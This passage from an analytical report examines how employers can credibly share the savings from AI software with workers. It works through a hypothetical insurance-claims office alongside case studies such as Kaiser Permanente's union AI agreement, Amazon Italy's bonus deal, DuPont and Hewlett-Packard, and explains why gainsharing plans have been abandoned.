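An outside accountant can remove much of the doubt. If the audit cost the claims office $30,000 a year, it would take 2 percent of the net gain. A formula based on hours would need little auditing because it uses only the number of settled claims, the paid hours and the software bill.

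Trustees can hold the money so that the employer can't take it back, as they did for the Pacific longshoremen. Kaiser Permanente pays into a training trust that it runs jointly with the unions. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) reports that Kaiser's contribution is rising from 0.5 to 0.7 percent of payroll, plus $4 million a year.

At the claims office, the owners could deposit $1.5 million with an independent trustee, who would return it after three years if the baseline was still in place and pay it to the clerks if it wasn't. At 8 percent interest, the deposit would cost $360,000 over the three years, about a quarter of what a believable promise is worth to the owners. Finding the cash would be difficult, since $1.5 million is most of a year's profit before AI. But the deposit works in an office without a union to take a broken promise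 to arbitration.

Where there is a union, a collective agreement with arbitration lets an outsider decide whether the employer has kept its word. In return, the employer takes on legal fees and gives up some control. In March 2026, Kaiser and the unions moved pay, bonuses and benefits from a national agreement into local ones. One of the unions, OFNHP (2026), told its members that they could better enforce those terms through their local grievance procedure.

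Access to arbitration may end when the contract expires. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), which it put to three unions, would bar arbitration of most grievances filed after a local contract expires. If the claims office fixed its baseline for three years under a contract with one year left, workers might be unable to take disputes about the promise to arbitration in the last two years.

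A legal duty, such as France's on profit sharing, binds an employer most firmly because the employer can't cancel it. Laws on workplace technology more often require employers to consult workers than to share the gains with them. Kochan and colleagues point to Norway, Finland, Germany and Spain, where workers can form works councils, elected bodies that employers must consult before introducing new technology. Consultation gives workers information about a new system before it arrives, but they still have to bargain for a share of the savings. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls on US lawmakers to strengthen bargaining through measures such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union.

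The last device is a promise of no layoffs. Firms have to make it before they introduce the software, because clerks can't take back a shortcut once managers have seen it. Under the 1999 agreement, Kaiser promised to move displaced workers to other jobs instead of laying them off. Workers moved to lower-paid jobs would keep their old pay rate for at least a year. The Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections* reported that Kaiser would have to keep workers on the payroll for a year if it couldn't find them new jobs, while similar agreements elsewhere normally let companies dismiss people on short notice with severance.

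If clerks at the claims office resign at the usual rate, a one-year limit like this would save only $0.1 million of the $1.6 million that a full guarantee costs. For that extra $0.1 million, the owners could drop the limit and make the promise much easier to believe.

The owners can cover part of the cost of the job guarantee out of the bonus, by setting it at half of whatever remains after the office has paid its surplus clerks. There is then no bonus in the first year, and the owners gain $1.45 million over three years. They would gain $2.25 million if the clerks helped without a job guarantee, and $0.9 million if the clerks held back.

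Kaiser's promise has a wide exception. The 1999 agreement provides for a joint review in "extraordinary circumstances", and its examples include technological changes that affect job classifications. A plan for sharing the gains from AI can't have that exception, because it is meant to cover software that changes jobs. The claims office could limit its exceptions to measurable events unrelated to the software, such as losing a named insurer or a fifth of its claims.

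### Kaiser Permanente's AI agreement

The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff among Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kaiser and its unions have worked in a formal partnership since 1997, after several years of strikes. For the 2025 contract they formed a separate group on AI, with 17 representatives from each side, which Kochan and colleagues observed. The group met six times between May and August, for more than 150 hours in total. It used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone makes a proposal. Job security came up mostly in passing. The researchers thought this was because the 1999 agreement already covered it.

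The hardest argument was over when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from the start, when managers are still deciding which problem a new tool should solve. Several union members described tools that Kaiser had bought before anyone asked the staff. Some managers thought workers couldn't realistically be involved until the rollout was being planned. Union members also asked several times for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that a list might not be feasible because Kaiser's regions and departments buy their own tools.

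The two sides approved the compromise on August 22, 2025. Nationally, a task force of five union and five management members will hear about planned technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regions, identify training needs and make recommendations. Either side can raise topics such as the use of AI in hiring, performance reviews or discipline. Locally, the agreement relies on Kaiser's roughly 3,500 unit-based teams, in which front-line staff and managers from one department meet regularly to improve the work. The teams will get training in innovation, and Kaiser will include their ideas for using technology in its online record of team projects so that other regions can copy them.

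The workers therefore have regular chances to be heard, but no veto. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) commits Kaiser to including employees' input from problem identification to evaluation. Kaiser must also inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI that monitors productivity or performance, and unions can pursue disputes about this only under their local contracts. In its summary for members, the Alliance calls these terms guardrails and a commitment that AI will support workers and not replace them. But Kochan and colleagues found no clear, enforceable guardrails in the agreement. Nothing in the text forbids replacing a worker, so protection against that still comes from the 1999 agreement.

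The AI text contains no terms for sharing the money that AI saves. The two sides settled pay separately and much less amicably, and the pay increases do not depend on those savings. Alliance unions held a five-day strike in October 2025, and the largest group of nurses in Southern California and Hawaii struck for four weeks early in 2026. In March the unions accepted raises of 21.5 percent over the life of the contract, the percentage Kaiser had offered in October. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), pay will grow by 30 percent on average, including step increases and other factors.

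Savings can still reach workers indirectly, through the bonus scheme. A joint task force looks for ways to cut costs, which helps staff meet the cost target that made up 67 percent of the 2025 plan. The new contracts raise the maximum bonus from $1,000 to $1,400 for years when Kaiser misses its financial gate. If the cost target keeps its weight, meeting it will be worth $938 of that. Paying each of the 160 clerks at the claims office $1,400 would cost $224,000, or 15 percent of the net gain, but a clerk would have little idea how much of the bonus came from AI.

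It is not certain how long the AI terms will last. Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining early in 2026, and Kochan and colleagues report that the parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract, but OFNHP says it is in a new "partnership addendum" along with the unit-based teams. Under Kaiser's March proposal, the addendum's first term would end on December 31, 2026, also the deadline for talks on rebuilding the partnership. If the two sides can't agree on a new term, the addendum lasts as long as the partnership agreement, so the AI terms depend on a relationship that has just had its worst dispute in 29 years.

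### Amazon's warehouses in Italy

Three Italian transport unions announced draft agreements with Amazon's logistics business on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement printed in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Amazon Italia Logistics* (2026), the unions say this is the first time the company has set up incentive pay through a union agreement. The maximum bonus is €1,100 for 2027, €1,150 for 2028 and €1,200 for 2029, and it depends on a collective target and on individual participation. Absences for reasons such as serious illness, maternity or paternity leave and bereavement count as attendance. The agreements also regulate the use of technology and ban worker profiling.

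The agreement covers about 14,000 people, according to il Giornale's *Da Amazon premi fino a 1.200 euro. E accordo sull’IA* (2026), so Amazon would pay at most about €15.4 million for 2027. Williams (2026), in *Amazon, agreement with unions*, reports that Stefano Malorgio, who leads one of the unions, put the number of workers at 16,000 and said a share of the productivity gains was finally going to them. He also said Amazon had agreed for the first time to discuss its work-organising algorithm with a union. Uil, another union federation, said there was still a long way to go.

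Amazon describes the terms more narrowly. In Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Amazon Italia*, the company calls the bonus an annual payment linked to attendance, and the technology terms a shared framework for tools that organise work and balance the flow between departments. Neither side describes a formula linking the bonus to savings from automation, so it would be a mistake to treat the bonus as a plan for sharing AI gains, whatever the unions call it.

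The agreements are more interesting as a way to limit the ratchet. A company that can't profile individual workers will find it harder to spot one with a faster method and make that method the standard for everyone. In July, the unions had already won a ban on using video surveillance images for discipline at all 57 Italian sites, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Amazon*. Attendance can't ratchet far either, because nobody can attend more than every shift.

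The collective target could ratchet up. The two sides will review the targets every six months, and the published terms don't make clear whether a review can raise one. If it can, the unions will at least take part in the review, but workers know only the most they can earn until 2029, not what they will have to do to earn it.

### What employers object to

Employers' first objection is that an enforceable promise takes away their flexibility. A three-year baseline is long when software changes several times a year. The net-gain formula partly addresses this, because the owners gain a dollar for every dollar they pay the clerks, however good the software gets. The objection is much stronger for price changes, because a formula based on hours keeps paying a bonus even after the insurers have negotiated lower prices that wipe out the gain. A union can agree to reopen the formula when the price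 changes without much risk, since both sides can read the insurers' contract.

A second worry is keeping company accounts confidential. The steel companies had the same worry about Kaiser Steel's plan in the 1960s. At Kaiser Permanente, when union members suggested joining the committees that choose technology, managers objected that many of the decisions involve financial or confidential matters or need specialist knowledge. For a bonus, an outside accountant can examine the books and report a single figure. The union has to trust the accountant, so the two sides should choose one together. The contract should also define which costs management may deduct, because the accountant can check the arithmetic but can't object to a cost the contract allows.

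Kaiser's managers spoke most often about speed, worrying that consulting staff would delay new tools. One said a contractual right to involvement "at inception" would produce endless grievances, because ideas and pilots start in so many places that nobody can say when inception was. The unions replied that staff spot design flaws early and that leaving them out causes the delays managers fear. Both sides accepted that moving too fast can mean expensive rework, but neither produced figures on which approach is quicker.

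Suppose the claims office gives the clerks four months' notice, about as much as New York's hotels must give, and uses the time to agree on the baseline and the job guarantee. Without the clerks' help the software would bring in $0.3 million a year, so the delay costs the owners $100,000. If the notice wins the clerks' help, the owners' half of the larger gain is $37,500 a month more than they would have made without their help. The owners then recover the cost of the delay in less than three months, or somewhat later if they also pay for a job guarantee. If the clerks don't believe the promise, the owners lose the $100,000.

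Whether workers believe the promise may depend on who makes it. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* presents it as a finding that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them, but in the full report this is a claim the representatives made to managers, who seemed to accept it. Kaiser's earlier move to electronic medical records gives the claim some support, since staff who struggled with the new system trusted advice from fellow union members trained to use it.

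Who represents the employer also matters. Few of the managers in Kaiser's AI group decided which technology to buy, and some of the union members wondered who did. Kochan and colleagues therefore want the executives who make those decisions on the task force. The equivalent at the claims office would be for the person who signs the software contract to also sign the promise to the clerks.

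## Why plans were abandoned and how to see it coming

The owners of the claims office could sign a three-year promise in good faith and want to get out of it after a year. Many employers have dropped sharing plans early, and some could have seen the trouble coming months before they acted.

### How long plans last

Schuster's article *Gainsharing*, which draws on research at more than 100 American and British firms, reports that many gainsharing plans end within five years, but it gives no percentage. Kaufman found that firms had dropped 23 percent of their Improshare plans by 1988, but his sample probably included plans too new to have failed yet.

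The figures for profit sharing in Germany are worse. *The Adoption and Termination of Profit Sharing for Employees* (Jirjahn, 2016) followed manufacturing sites in Lower Saxony from 1994 to 1996. About 17 percent of them shared profit with their employees in 1994, and 51 percent of those had stopped two years later. Over the same period, 8 percent of the sites without a plan started one, so the total fell only to about 15 percent, too small a change to reveal how many plans had ended.

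Losing 51 percent of plans in two years means losing about 30 percent a year. At that rate, only a third would last the three years for which the claims office wants to fix its baseline. The true rate may be lower, because a manager's careless answer in one of the two surveys would look like a plan being started or dropped.

Estimates of how common the plans are vary with the type of plan counted. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Flexing your Remuneration* cites a 1928 study in which 64 percent of American firms had introduced bonus or profit-sharing schemes. *Using a Productivity Measurement Model to Drive Gainsharing* (Rossler, 1988) cites a 1982 study that found gainsharing at 15 percent of American companies with at least 500 employees. *Pay-for-Performance* (Cannon, 2007) cites a consultancy's survey in which 90 percent of companies had some kind of broad-based performance pay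 by 2007, up from 51 percent in 1991. That category probably includes individual bonuses, so it is a poor guide to how many firms share gains. NCEO's count, the most current, covers only share ownership and includes more than 6,400 American companies with an ESOP.

*Determinants of the Survival of Gainsharing Programs* (Kim, 1999) used a 1992 survey of 211 organisations to find out which plans lasted. Plans were more likely to survive if employees had voted for them, if a union helped to run them, if new staff received training and if the bonus group was small. Financially healthy firms and labour-intensive firms kept their plans longer. A plan's success in meeting its goals was also linked to survival, but much more weakly for young plans than for old ones. Employers therefore seem to drop many young plans for reasons that have little to do with whether the plans work.

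These are only associations, but one is a warning for offices that install AI. When the claims office installs the software, the clerks' pay falls from 74 to 65 percent of total costs, so the work becomes less labour-intensive.

### Pay at risk at DuPont

In January 1989, the fibres business of the American chemical company DuPont tied part of its employees' pay to profit goals. Personnel Journal's *Du Pont builds stakeholders* (1989) describes a plan that covered staff at every level and paid out each February on a sliding scale. DuPont worked hard to explain it. According to Schuster, employees could lose 6 percent in a bad year and gain up to 14 percent in a good one.

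DuPont planned to run the experiment for three years but cancelled it in 1990, after 18 months. Employees were unlikely to get a bonus that year, and the effect on the company's culture was so bad that management gave up.

For a clerk on $60,000, the same terms would mean losing $3,600 or gaining $8,400. If every year brought one or the other, the clerk would come out ahead on average as long as more than three years in ten were good. But people plan their rent and loans around their salary, and a company's profit depends on prices and demand that its staff can't control.

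The early sign was a forecast that results would fall short. When a plan pays in February on the previous year's results, managers can see this coming months ahead, but by then they can only enforce the pay cut or cancel it. DuPont's cancellation spared its employees a loss, so it hardly broke a promise to them. But it showed that the company was unwilling to enforce the loss, and an employer that won't do that has no reason to offer such a large gain.

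On November 28, 1990, DuPont adopted a plan that gave employees stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. Under DuPont's *Corporate Sharing Plan* (1990), that price could not be lower than the market price on the day of the grant. Employees would gain if the shares rose and lose nothing if they fell. The document doesn't link the options to the fibres plan, so the timing may be a coincidence, but options don't have the feature that had caused the trouble. Employees would also lose nothing on the options if the company failed, unlike United Airlines employees, who had paid for their shares with their wages.

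AI makes this kind of loss more likely because rivals can buy the same software and force prices down. Clerks with 6 percent of their pay at risk could then lose $3,600 each, just after doing everything the office asked of them.

It is safer to leave base pay alone and hold back part of the bonus in good years. Of the 36 firms with gainsharing plans that GAO interviewed, 20 held 5 to 33 percent of the bonus in reserve. If the claims office held back 20 percent of the clerks' $750,000 each year for two years, it would have $300,000, enough to pay each of the 160 clerks $1,875 in the first year without a gain.

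### Hewlett-Packard's thirteen experiments

In the 1990s, managers at 13 Hewlett-Packard sites asked to try paying teams for their results. The company had no bonus system at the time. The plans tied 10 to 20 percent of an employee's pay to their team's performance, according to CBS News' *How NOT to Do Incentive Pay*.

The San Diego site set three levels of production goals. Managers expected 90 percent of teams to reach the first level, half to reach the second, and 10 to 15 percent to reach the third, which was worth $150 to $200 a month to each member. For the first six months, nearly every team reached one of the top two levels. The plan cost more than managers had budgeted, so they raised the targets.

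If the claims office paid $50, $100 and $175 a month for its own three levels and made the same forecast, it would budget about $152,000 a year for 160 clerks. If half of the teams reached the second level and the other half the third, it would owe $264,000. The extra $112,000 would be far less than the $1.2 million a year that the clerks' help is worth. But a manager with a fixed bonus budget would see a 73 percent overspend and raise the targets. Hewlett-Packard's staff could have experienced a ratchet even if their managers didn't intend one.

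Raising the targets made things worse. Some employees had taken out loans for cars and houses and had trouble repaying them when their bonuses shrank. Teams lost money when other units delivered parts late. Strong teams refused to accept less experienced colleagues, so fewer people and less knowledge moved between teams. Managers responded to complaints by redesigning the system, which produced more complaints. The company scrapped the experiment within three years, and employees threw a party to celebrate.

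In *Promise and peril in implementing pay-for-performance*, Beer, Cannon and colleagues (2004) examined managers' decisions at 12 of the 13 sites and found that the managers thought the plans cost more than they were worth. According to Cannon, employees had come to see the plan as a nuisance that took time from more valuable work. Since both sides were glad to see it end, ending it was probably right, even though the plan had failed.

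Michael Beer, a Harvard professor who has advised companies on pay, argues more broadly that the more a company uses money as a goal, the more dysfunction it gets. The Hewlett-Packard case only weakly supports this, because the company had set its targets too low, paid for results that depended on other units and then changed the rules, any of which could have spoiled a plan. The German bakeries' bonus raised sales and profit without such trouble, although the trial lasted only three months, which left less time for problems to appear.

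Governments make the same mistake when they budget for bonuses. Cannon reports that British policymakers underestimated how quickly doctors would meet new performance standards and ended up owing them about $700 million more than planned.

Employers can avoid the problem by paying a share of a gain they have received, as the net-gain formula does. Fixed payments for reaching thresholds do not protect employers from it, and they are riskier with AI than with older equipment because a software update can lift every team over the top threshold in a week.

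### When new equipment overtakes the formula

GAO interviewed officials at an industrial corporation with sales of about $800 million that was phasing out individual incentive pay, which covered about 1,000 of its 15,000 employees. The officials said the scheme cost too much to administer and that automation was reducing individual workers' influence on output. Workers' limited influence on output had also restricted incentive pay across American factories. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time rates tighten their grip on manufacturing industries* (1982), incentive plans were concentrated where workers could strongly affect the rate of output, and machines set the pace in much of the rest of manufacturing.

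This is a good reason to drop a bonus meant to make people work faster, but a weaker reason to drop a plan that shares the savings from a machine, because clerks can have a fair claim to part of a saving they no longer control. Owners and clerks should write down which purpose their plan has, since owners who thought they were paying for effort will try to get out of it once software sets the pace.

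Another company in GAO's study kept its incentives working by giving them top priority and constantly reviewing the time standards. An official said that its production workers regularly earned 30 to 35 percent above their wage rate and that its profits were higher than any competitor's. Revising a standard therefore doesn't have to destroy trust. A revision is easier to defend when the job itself has changed than when managers change targets because bonuses are over budget, as they did at Hewlett-Packard.

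Schuster advises firms to make large investments before they start a gainsharing plan, especially if the investments will cut jobs, because unusually heavy spending on equipment makes the plan's measurements unreliable. But Kim's list of factors linked to plan survival includes major capital investment. Both could be right if firms that invest heavily are the ones that expect to stay in business. Schuster's advice is hard to follow with AI, since the vendor may release several new versions a year and the investment never ends.

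A single upgrade can make the claims office's baseline useless. Three quarters of its 720,000 claims are simple and took 0.4 hours each before AI, and the rest took 0.8. The software cuts these times to 0.32 and 0.64 hours. If a new version then settles every simple claim without a clerk, the clerks are left with 180,000 difficult claims, which take 115,200 hours, enough work for 64 people.

If the plan counts only the claims that clerks handle, the average time per claim rises from 0.4 to 0.64 hours. That is above the baseline of 0.5, so the clerks get no bonus even though the office now uses 60 percent fewer hours. If the plan counts all 720,000 claims, the office has saved 244,800 hours against the pre-software baseline, worth $8.16 million. After the $0.9 million AI bill, half of the gain comes to about $56,700 for each of the 64 clerks, nearly as much as their salary. Either formula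 would probably be abandoned after its first payday.

The office could repair the plan by treating the two kinds of claim separately. On the difficult claims, the clerks have saved 28,800 hours compared with the old times, worth $960,000. Half of that would give each of the 64 clerks who stay $7,500. The remaining $7.2 million comes from claims that no clerk handles, and $6.3 million of it is left after paying for the AI. The 136 clerks who have lost their jobs since the software arrived have the strongest case for that money, and half of it would give each of them about $23,200 a year. The parties would need to agree on this split before the upgrade, because afterwards the 64 who stay would have to vote to give up most of a $56,700 bonus.

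Price changes can make a bonus formula just as obsolete. Schuster describes a firm that started gainsharing at two plants while competition was holding down its prices and inflation was raising its costs. Productivity rose substantially, but the formula produced very few bonuses, and both plants later had 16-week strikes. At another company, four badly designed plans at one site paid some employees small bonuses and others 20 to 30 percent a week, with no measurable improvement in productivity.

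Both companies could have noticed the problem by keeping a second measure that didn't affect anyone's pay. In one plan that Schuster evaluated, the bonus depended on the ratio of labour costs to sales, and output per hour served as a check. The two moved together, so management could be confident that it was paying for real gains. The claims office could check its bonus against total paid hours per settled claim, adjusted for the type of claim. If the bonus rose but hours didn't fall, or hours fell but no bonus was paid, the formula would need attention.

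### Britain's tax relief for profit-related pay

From 1987, the British government let employees receive part of their pay free of income tax if that part rose and fell with their employer's profit. In 1991, the government made all of this profit-linked pay tax-free, up to £4,000 a year or 20 percent of pay, whichever was lower. A basic-rate taxpayer who received the full £4,000 then saved £1,000 a year.

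An employer could give its staff that saving without sharing anything new, by relabelling £4,000 of existing salary as profit-related pay and choosing a profit target it was almost sure to meet. It could also keep the saving for itself, by replacing £4,000 of taxed salary with £3,000 of tax-free pay, which left the employee's take-home pay unchanged.

Millions of people joined such schemes, and the cost to the government grew. In November 1996, it announced that it would phase out the relief. The ceiling fell to £2,000 in 1998 and £1,000 in 1999, and the relief ended in 2000. To keep take-home pay unchanged, an employer then had to pay more than £1,000 a year in extra salary for each person who had received the maximum.

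The steps gave employers about three years to adjust, but they could not save a scheme that both sides had wanted only for the tax advantage. Employers with another motive could carry on. For example, the Institute for Employment Studies notes that bonuses and profit shares don't add to fixed labour costs. Where a scheme had only relabelled people's salaries, little profit sharing was lost when it ended.

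From the first day, a union can check whether a plan like this depends on its tax break by working out what each side would get at the ordinary tax rate. If neither would get anything, the plan will last only as long as the tax break. The same test would apply to any subsidy for sharing the gains from AI, including government support for a 32-hour week. ESOPs also depend partly on tax breaks, but workers keep the shares already in their accounts if the law changes.

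### Managers who change their minds

A plan can also end because the people in charge stop wanting it. Schuster describes a company that included all hourly and salaried staff in a bonus plan to bring them closer together, then abruptly removed every white-collar employee from the formula. The factory workers earned no bonuses after that. They believed management had manipulated the formula and gave notice through their union to end the plan, and Schuster adds that ill will remained.

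If most of the savings had come from the offices, the new formula may have shown none simply because it left out office staff. But management had changed the formula on its own, so the workers had no reason to believe an innocent explanation. The warning sign was the sudden change of philosophy. Nothing in Schuster's account suggests that anyone tried to repair the plan before the union ended it.

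In Jirjahn's German data, managers who thought very highly of profit sharing were more likely to introduce it, even after adjusting for firm size and type. Some of them dropped it when the results disappointed them, but managers who favored it also did a lot to keep plans going. Jirjahn suggests that these managers put more effort into explaining the plan and earning trust, which helps it succeed. If so, a plan is in danger when its main supporter leaves.

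Neglect can also lead firms to abandon a plan. At a maker of specialised parts in GAO's study, managers assumed that their plan would need no further attention once it was in place. It had paid no bonus in two years, and the official in charge wanted to end it.

A bonus plan is especially at risk if the company is sold after successful automation. If a buyer pays eight times yearly profit, the claims office is worth $26.4 million without a plan and $20.4 million with one that pays the clerks $750,000 a year. The owners could therefore gain $6 million by cancelling the plan just before they sell. The software also makes a sale more tempting because it has raised the price of the business by $12 million. The clerks should ask for a clause that binds any buyer to the plan, or that pays them a fixed part of the sale price if the plan ends.

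Involving a union makes the plan less dependent on one manager. *Unionization, Union Involvement, and the Performance of Gainsharing Programs* (Kim and Voos, 1997) studied 217 American and Canadian workplaces that had tried gainsharing. Plans in unionised workplaces did better than those in non-union workplaces if the union helped run them, and worse if it didn't. Managers rated the plans' success themselves, and unions may choose to join plans that already look promising, but the finding is still a reason for managers not to exclude the union.

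### A review routine

Schuster recommends checking a gainsharing plan monthly in its first year and less often after that, with a formal evaluation after two or three years. An evaluation led one workplace to change how it measured gains and to include employees other than hourly workers, and the revised plan did better. Where software changes several times a year, quarterly checks should continue for as long as the plan does.

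The table sets out a routine for a joint committee at the claims office. The committee should include one clerk from each of several teams and the manager who signs the software contract. The thresholds are starting points for negotiation.

| When | What to check | What should lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Forecast of this year's bonus | It is a third below last year's: warn the clerks now and prepare to use the reserve |
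| Every quarter | Bonus against paid hours per settled claim | One moves by 5 percent and the other doesn't: examine the formula |
| Every quarter | Share of claims settled without a clerk | It has risen by 10 percentage points: reopen the baseline |
| Every quarter | Price per claim and total AI bill | Either has changed by 5 percent: recalculate the net gain |
| Every quarter | Shortcuts that teams share with each other | The number has halved: ask the clerks why |
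| Every year | Whether clerks can explain their last bonus | Fewer than half can: repeat the training |
| Every year | Outside audit of the figures | The auditor disputes a deduction: correct the bonus and publish the result |
| Every year | Vote by the clerks on continuing | A majority is against: redesign the plan or end it |

The question about explaining the bonus matters because workers may not understand how they earn it. In one survey that Cannon cites, only 29 percent of respondents clearly understood how their performance affected their rewards. Turnover makes this worse. If 30 of the 160 clerks left each year and were replaced, only about 57 of the original group would remain after five years, and the other clerks would have joined after the bonus was first explained.

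Outside these triggers, the baseline should stay fixed for its three years. A new software version that only speeds up existing work is not a reason to reopen it, because the net-gain formula already adjusts for such updates. If the owners want to reset the baseline early for another reason, they should pay the two years' bonus that the contract sets for this.

A renegotiation should use figures that both sides have already seen. If the committee publishes the quarterly results, nobody will learn at the bargaining table that the software now settles half the claims on its own. The new baseline should apply only to future work, and the clerks should receive everything they earned under the old one.

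### Ending a plan without breaking trust

A small manufacturer in GAO's study, with sales of about $24 million, started a plan that covered all its staff but had no clear goals. Employees never understood why they received a bonus one month and not the next. After about 15 months, the company ran into serious financial trouble and abruptly dropped the plan. A union official thought this left relations between workers and management twice as bad as before the plan.

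Some plans are meant to be temporary. A division of a very large manufacturer used gainsharing at four of its smaller plants until its engineers could set time standards for individual incentives. Savings averaged less than 1 percent of labour costs over four years, but a company official said that productivity had improved and the plans were worth continuing for the time being. Ending them once the standards were ready would not be a failure. At Kaiser Steel, the bonus lost much of its appeal as payments fell, but the job guarantee still gave workers the security they needed during modernisation.

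The claims office can tell that its plan has done its job when the clerks no longer improve the results. If the software stops needing their corrections, the owners no longer gain anything from the bonus. The clerks still have a claim to the saving they helped create, so the office could turn part of the bonus into a permanent raise. Moving half of it into base pay would give each clerk about $2,340 a year and cost the owners $375,000.

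If the gain itself has disappeared, the office can copy the British phase-out and pay half of the old bonus in the first year, a quarter in the second and nothing after that. For a bonus pool of $750,000, this would cost $562,500. With a reserve of $300,000, the owners would have to find the other $262,500 over two years.

The clerks should vote on ending the plan as well as on starting it. At half of the firms in GAO's study, staff voted on the plan before it started, and about half of those firms held another vote later. Employees always chose to continue, nearly always by at least as large a margin. Firms with unpopular plans may have avoided a second vote, but a vote forces management to explain its reasons while there is still time to try something else.

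The office should give at least six months' notice, publish a final audit and pay out the remaining reserve. It should keep its no-layoff promise for at least a year after the last bonus, because the clerks' shortcuts will keep saving hours after the payments stop.
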